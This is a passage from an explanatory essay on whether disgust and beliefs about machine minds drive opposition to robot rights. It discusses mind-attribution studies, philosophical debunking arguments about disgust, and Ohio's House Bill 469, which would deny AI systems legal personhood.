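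Attitudes to technology mattered more. German speakers with little liking for technical systems found the robot with a mind 2.00 points eerier than the other, while those who liked such systems found it only 0.97 points eerier. The Americans showed a similar but smaller difference (1.67 against 1.00). Appel and colleagues also found that the robot's mind bothered people less when the robot worked in nursing. Neither pattern looks much like a reaction to a fixed moral boundary, since a nursing robot that feels mixes machine and mind as much as any other robot that feels. Gray and Wegner acknowledge that the uncanny valley has several causes and point out that monkeys show the effect too.

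### How much of the link with disgust runs through mind attribution

None of these experiments reports whether disgust-prone people respond differently to a feeling machine. Researchers could approach the question by surveying the same people on disgust sensitivity, mind attribution and support for robot rights. They would then probably use mediation analysis, which splits the link between two measures into a part that runs through a third measure and a part that does not.

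Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra point of disgust sensitivity goes with 0.30 points less support for robot rights. It also goes with 0.10 points less mind attribution. When disgust sensitivity is held constant, each extra point of mind attribution goes with 0.50 points more support. Then

part through mind attribution = −0.10 × 0.50 = −0.05

remaining part = −0.30 − (−0.05) = −0.25

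If two people are two points apart on disgust sensitivity, the model predicts that the more disgust-prone person's support for robot rights will be 0.6 points lower. Only 0.1 points of that difference comes from thinking that robots have less of a mind. If disgust-prone people opposed robot rights only for that reason, it would account for the whole difference.

A result like this would fit the category-violation explanation, but the remaining −0.25 includes everything the measure of mind attribution doesn't account for. Some of it could come from religion, sexual conservatism, general fearfulness or error in that measure. To learn whether the rest reflects a concern about boundaries, the researchers would have to measure that concern and add it to the model.

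The calculation also assumes a causal order. Disgust lowers mind attribution, and lower mind attribution then reduces support. In a cross-sectional survey, which measures everything at one time, the answers cannot show which came first. Perhaps people who are disgusted by the idea of robot rights oppose it straight away, and only afterwards decide that robots have no minds. If the three measures are standardised, the same invented data give these figures for the second order:

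effect of disgust on support = −0.30

effect of support on mind attribution, with disgust held constant ≈ 0.54

part through support ≈ −0.30 × 0.54 ≈ −0.16

remaining part ≈ −0.10 − (−0.16) = 0.06

Both models reproduce the correlations among the three measures perfectly, so no statistical test on these data can distinguish them. In the first model, a belief about robot minds is a small part of the reason disgust-prone people oppose robot rights, whereas in the second, that belief is a rationalisation of their opposition.

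Gray and Wegner faced the same difficulty in the experiment before the one with the supercomputer. Participants watched a 12-second video of Kaspar, a childlike robot, filmed either from the front or from behind, where only its wiring showed. Those who saw the front found Kaspar more unnerving (1.77 against 1.32) and credited it with more feeling, which statistically accounted for part of their unease. But the unease might have come first and led them to credit Kaspar with feeling. The researchers acknowledged that this evidence was correlational, so they then varied the computer's feelings directly.

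### Denying minds to what repels

Someone who finds a robot repellent has a motive to decide that it feels nothing. If it does feel, they may owe it something, and they would rather avoid the robot.

*Purity and Danger* gives reason to look for such a process, but the closest evidence is about dangerous robots rather than disgusting ones. *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (2020) tested the popular idea that a robot shows a humanlike mind when it decides to hurt someone. In its experiments, harmful behaviour made people see robots as less human. The study shows that a bad opinion of a machine can lower people's estimate of its mind. Disgust might or might not have the same effect, because an attack also gives people evidence about how a robot works, which a foul smell does not.

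Goodwill toward a robot can raise people's estimate of what it feels. Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017), in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, asked 129 people in Japan to imagine that a relative's housework robot had broken down. Participants who imagined repairing it credited it with more capacity for pleasure than those who imagined only moving it to the next room. They also agreed more that it had moral rights and were more reluctant to throw it away. The stories were otherwise the same, so the robot's behavior could not explain the difference. Participants who imagined the relative making the repair showed no such change. The effect was weaker when the researchers combined pleasure with other feelings such as pain and fear, and they had recruited participants through acquaintances, so the experiment should be repeated with a larger sample.

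Cruelty can have a similar effect to kindness. Ward and co-authors found that people attributed more capacity for pain to a robot when someone deliberately harmed it. In PsyPost's *People attribute minds to robots and corpses that are targets of harm*, Ward suggests that when people sense wrongdoing, they assume there must be a victim. By the same reasoning, someone who sees nothing wrong with burning a household robot would have no need to assume that it feels pain.

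To test the effect of disgust, researchers could show everyone the same robot with the same account of what it can feel, but make it filthy for half of them. If those participants thought the robot felt less, disgust would be the cause. This would test only disgust at a particular robot, not people's general proneness to disgust, which is harder to vary. Researchers might instead measure that proneness at the start and follow the same people for a few years as they meet more robots, to see whether their beliefs about robots' minds or their views on robots' rights change first.

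So far, there is evidence that describing a robot as able to feel makes people more protective of it, and that imagining taking care of a robot makes people think it can feel. The correlation of 0.60 that Pauketat and Anthis found between expecting future AIs to have minds and supporting AI rights could therefore reflect both effects, but a single survey cannot show how much each contributes.

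## Whether an origin in disgust discredits the opposition

Suppose a future survey finds that disgust does lead some people to oppose robot rights. Supporters would be tempted to call that opposition squeamishness and ignore it. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it attacks a belief through its cause. It has three steps:

1. A judgment that comes from disgust does not track whether a being can be wronged. (Partly empirical, because it depends on what triggers disgust, and partly moral, because it depends on what it takes to wrong someone.)
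2. Some opposition to robot rights comes from disgust. (Entirely empirical.)
3. That opposition therefore lacks support unless other reasons back it. (An inference, which assumes that a judgment gets no support from a process that doesn't track what the judgment is about.)

A process tracks a fact if its output would have been different had the fact been different. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees doesn't track the temperature, even when the temperature happens to be 20 degrees.

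Step 2 is far from established. Nobody has tested it on robot rights, and making people disgusted in the laboratory hardly changes their moral judgments. But the argument might fail even if step 2 were true.

### Kass's defence of repugnance

The best-known defence of disgust as a moral guide is about cloning. In 1997, soon after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, the bioethicist Leon Kass called for a ban on human cloning in *The New Republic*. He expanded the essay in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1998). Kass concedes that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them, though he doesn't think this is always an improvement. But in crucial cases, he says, repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate ...".

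Kass's examples include incest between a consenting father and daughter, sex with animals and eating human flesh. Hardly anyone can give an argument that fully accounts for their horror at these things, but Kass thinks this is no reason to distrust it. He concludes that widespread revulsion is prima facie evidence of a violation, so the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to dismiss it as timidity or superstition.

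Kass also gives reasons that a reader can assess without feeling revulsion. He argues that cloning would confuse the child's identity, turn procreation into manufacture and give parents despotic control over who their child is.

Kass was not writing about robots, but he complains that technology blurs "once-given natural boundaries". This resembles the category-violation explanation, except that Kass offers it as a justification. He could also accept step 1 and deny that it matters. He thinks people who feel repugnance at cloning are detecting damage to things they rightly hold dear, such as the bond between parents and children, as well as any wrong to the clone. An opponent of robot marriage could likewise say that his disgust is about marriage, not the robot.

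Kass's defence depends on the revulsion being widespread, though, and there is little sign of that here. Surveys have not asked how disgusting people find robot rights, and even robot brothels and mind uploading got average disgust ratings below the midpoint. His examples are also selective. Disgust seems a reliable moral guide when the examples are incest and cannibalism, which nearly everyone already condemns, but much less so when they include interracial marriage, which has also disgusted people.

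### Nussbaum and Kelly

According to Fischer's *Disgust as Heuristic*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote in 2004 that disgust is "especially likely to be normatively distorted" and irrational as a guide to wrongness. One of her main reasons is that the Nazis and other genocidal movements have used the rhetoric of repugnance to justify genocide. She is more favourable to anger. One can ask an angry person who was hurt and then check the answer, but a disgusted person may have nothing to point to except the disgust.

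Disgust might lead people to deny that robots feel anything, much as it can lead them to dehumanise other people. If so, the debunking argument would also apply to some people who say they oppose robot rights because machines feel nothing.

Daniel Kelly bases his criticism on the evolution of disgust. *Selective Debunking Arguments, Folk Psychology, and Empirical Moral Psychology* describes disgust as two mechanisms that have become entangled, one guarding against poisonous food and the other against parasites and infection. Evolution later recruited the combined system to enforce social norms and group boundaries, but the system still gives many false alarms and treats contact as contaminating. These properties are useful against disease, but in moral life they produce irrational worries about taint. Kelly concludes that disgust is "not even a vaguely reliable indicator of moral wrongness".

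He also points out that people differ greatly in what disgusts them. When only one side of a moral dispute feels disgust, it can't cite that feeling as evidence, because the two sides disagree partly about whether the feeling is well calibrated. This applies to robot rights, an idea that some people find repellent and others find merely silly or even reasonable.

Kelly's general principle is that we should discount intuitions from a psychological mechanism that turns out to be "problematic in a relevant way". He does not think that every evolutionary explanation discredits the judgment it explains. He admits that he can't define "problematic" and expects to decide case by case. This leaves room for people to judge a mechanism problematic mainly when they dislike the intuitions it produces.

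### Replies from disgust's defenders

Fischer groups the defenders' replies into two charges. The first is that the criticisms prove too much. Anger, fear and compassion also give false alarms, vary between cultures and have evolutionary histories that don't match their present moral use, so the same criticisms would discredit every emotion. The second is that the criticisms prove too little, because they show that disgust can mislead people but not that it usually does.

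A little probability makes the second charge clearer. How much someone should learn from his own disgust at a proposal depends on a ratio:

odds that it is wrong, after feeling disgust = odds before × (chance of disgust if it is wrong / chance of disgust if it is not)

Suppose a man thinks a proposal has a 30% chance of being wrong, which is odds of 3 to 7, and then finds that it disgusts him. If wrong proposals disgust him 60% of the time and acceptable ones 30% of the time, the ratio of the two rates is 2, and his odds should rise to 6 to 7, or about 46%. If both disgust him equally often, the ratio is 1 and he should stay at 30%. Kelly in effect holds that the ratio is about 1, while Kass needs it to be well above 1. The defenders of disgust are right that a list of false alarms doesn't settle whether disgust is evidence of wrongness, since a ratio of 2 allows many of them. But nobody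 can measure the ratio without first agreeing on which proposals are wrong.

Gray and Wegner found that people were more uneasy about a computer when they read that it could feel. This unease may not be disgust, but someone who treated it as a reason to refuse robots protection might refuse it most readily to those with the best claim to it.

Some defenders of disgust have tried to identify what it tracks. Alexandra Plakias proposed in 2013 that moral disgust tracks social contamination, meaning bad behaviour that spreads by imitation. Fischer objects that taking office supplies home spreads easily but disgusts almost nobody, whereas a notorious case of consensual cannibalism disgusts people but would never have caught on. Even if Plakias is right, her proposal gives little help to opponents of robot rights. Recognising a robot's rights in one country might well encourage others to follow,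 but that would be bad only if the rights were a mistake, and Plakias leaves such questions to ethics.

Fischer prefers to see disgust as triggering a mental shortcut by which we judge something wrong if it is disgusting and we wouldn't do it. Opponents of robot rights already wouldn't grant those rights, so under this shortcut their verdict depends entirely on their disgust.

In *Being Appropriately Disgusted*, Besong separates two of Kelly's claims: that disgust deserves no weight in judging an action, and that it should play no part in motivating people. The distinction matters because disgust could also help robots. Disgust at a video of a man burning a household robot as it pleads might lead someone to campaign for a law against such cruelty. On Kelly's view, neither that person's disgust nor an opponent's should count in judging the law.

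### True beliefs with bad origins

The most familiar objection to debunking is that the origin of a belief doesn't show that the belief is false, just as a stuck thermometer sometimes shows the right temperature. Kelly accepts this. He imagines a person who feels disgust at everything that is really wrong and nothing else. He says her judgments would all be justified, but by whatever standard makes them correct, not by her disgust.

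The objection therefore doesn't refute step 3, which is only the claim that the opposition lacks support. It does limit what supporters of robot rights can gain from the argument. A person who discovers that his opposition came from disgust has a reason to reconsider, but not yet a reason to support anything. How much he should change his view depends on his other beliefs. A voter who accepts that a household robot suffers when its owner burns it already has a reason to support a cruelty law, so if he opposed it only out of disgust, he should probably change his mind. Someone with no opinion about whether robots have feelings should become undecided instead.

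### Debunking sympathy

Supporters of robot rights also have feelings with questionable origins. People show more sympathy for humanlike robots than for spider-like ones, although a humanlike shell has no obvious connection to the capacity to suffer. Kelly's principle isn't specific to one emotion, so it covers this sympathy too. If a cute robot vacuum cleaner gets protection and an ugly machine that suffers gets none, sympathy based on appearance has misled people as badly as disgust could have.

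Sympathy for robots is a slightly better guide than disgust at them, because people care more about robots described as able to feel, so sympathy at least roughly tracks whether a robot can feel. No comparable evidence exists for disgust. But a company can design a machine to cry out whether or not it feels anything, and sympathy would then be a poor guide because, like disgust, it responds to superficial cues. A consistent debunker would discount both feelings and examine how the machine works internally.

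### Reasons that need neither disgust nor a view about feeling

Many opponents could fully accept the debunking argument and still oppose robot rights. One reason is that such rights could let humans avoid accountability. Suppose a delivery robot with legal personhood and no money breaks a pedestrian's leg. If the law treats the robot as the responsible party, the pedestrian has to sue a defendant that can't pay, while the company that sent it out escapes liability. This objection doesn't depend on whether the robot feels or whether anyone is disgusted by it.

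Concern about accountability is a good reason to be wary of letting robots own property or bear liability, but almost no reason to oppose a law against cruelty to them. The law forbids a dog's owner to torture it, and still typically holds him responsible when it bites someone.

Opponents can also argue that concern is limited and that humans and animals have a prior claim on it. If a county has one inspector who can investigate only 500 cruelty complaints a year, each visit to a robot means one fewer to a dog or a horse. This argument is reasonable while robot suffering is doubtful and animal suffering is not. It would weaken if people became confident that robots suffer, because limited resources justify setting priorities but not excluding a group altogether. It also has little force against rights that require few resources to respect.

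### Ohio's House Bill 469

On September 23, 2025, Republican Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* (2025), which would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law and bar them from any form of legal personhood. They could not own property, run a company, or marry a human or another AI. The bill would make such a marriage void but sets no punishment for attempting one.

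The bill has no preamble giving reasons, but its contents suggest some. Seven of its twelve sections are about liability, oversight and safety. Owners and users would be responsible for harm their AI causes, and developers could be liable for defects. Calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not by itself excuse anyone. An AI system could not bear liability itself (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*).

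Claggett's stated reasons are also mostly about accountability. In Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), he says courts must be able to find that the human did wrong, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, said it would stop companies from blaming their AI agents for harm. The marriage ban has a practical purpose, since a spouse may make medical and financial decisions for their partner.

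Accountability doesn't explain everything in the bill. The law can hold an owner responsible for a dog without declaring that dogs feel nothing, so it could do the same for AI. The worry about medical decisions also doesn't explain the ban on marriage between two AIs, though the drafters may have wanted to leave no loophole.

Claggett also argues from categories, contrasting machines with humans made in the image of God and saying that a donkey able to speak would still not be a human. Fox News reports that he wants the law to draw a clear line between person and program. His reasoning resembles the version of the category-violation explanation in which people object without disgust. But a donkey can feel, and people can support laws against cruelty to donkeys without thinking them human. His comparison is therefore a better argument against robot personhood than against protecting robots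 from abuse.

There is less evidence for a purity explanation. In these reported remarks, Claggett calls the part of the bill on AI marriage "amusing" and doesn't describe such marriages as degrading, unnatural or unclean. His appeal to the image of God could go with a high purity score, since the questionnaire has an item about God, but it invokes a religious doctrine and doesn't express disgust. The bill also doesn't restrict sex robots or romantic chatbots, which would be the most likely targets of a legislator worried about sexual purity.

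Public reasons may differ from private ones, but the group studies can't reveal Claggett's motives either. Suppose disgust sensitivity correlates at 0.2 with opposition to robot rights and both scores follow a bell curve. About 56% of the more opposed half of the population would be in the more disgust-prone half, compared with 50% if there were no link. A guess that a particular opponent is more disgust-prone than most people would be right only slightly more often than a coin toss, and even a correct guess wouldn't show that disgust caused his opposition.

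Some of the wording may not be Claggett's own. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would also declare AI non-sentient and, in nearly the same words, deny it consciousness, "self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". In testimony published by the Missouri House of Representatives (2026), supporters base their case on accountability and human dignity.

Ohio Capital Journal reported several objections to the Ohio bill, but none were made for the sake of AI. TechNet, an industry group, called the definition of AI too broad and the liability rules an existential risk for developers. Cory Scott of Cleveland State University warned that the definition would cover spellcheck and GPS. He also wanted the bill to say "consciousness" instead of "sentience", because animals are sentient but nobody considers them rational decision-makers. Claggett said he would tighten the definition.

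The Ohio House of Representatives' official page for *House Bill 469* lists three committee hearings, the last on November 13, 2025. In spring 2026 the House still showed the bill in the Technology and Innovation Committee, which Claggett chairs, with no vote to send it to the full House. *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline* (Ford, 2026) reported in November that eight AI bills were in that committee and that Ohio was unlikely to pass major AI regulation before the end of the year. House Bill 469 will lapse if it does not pass before the 2025–2026 session ends.
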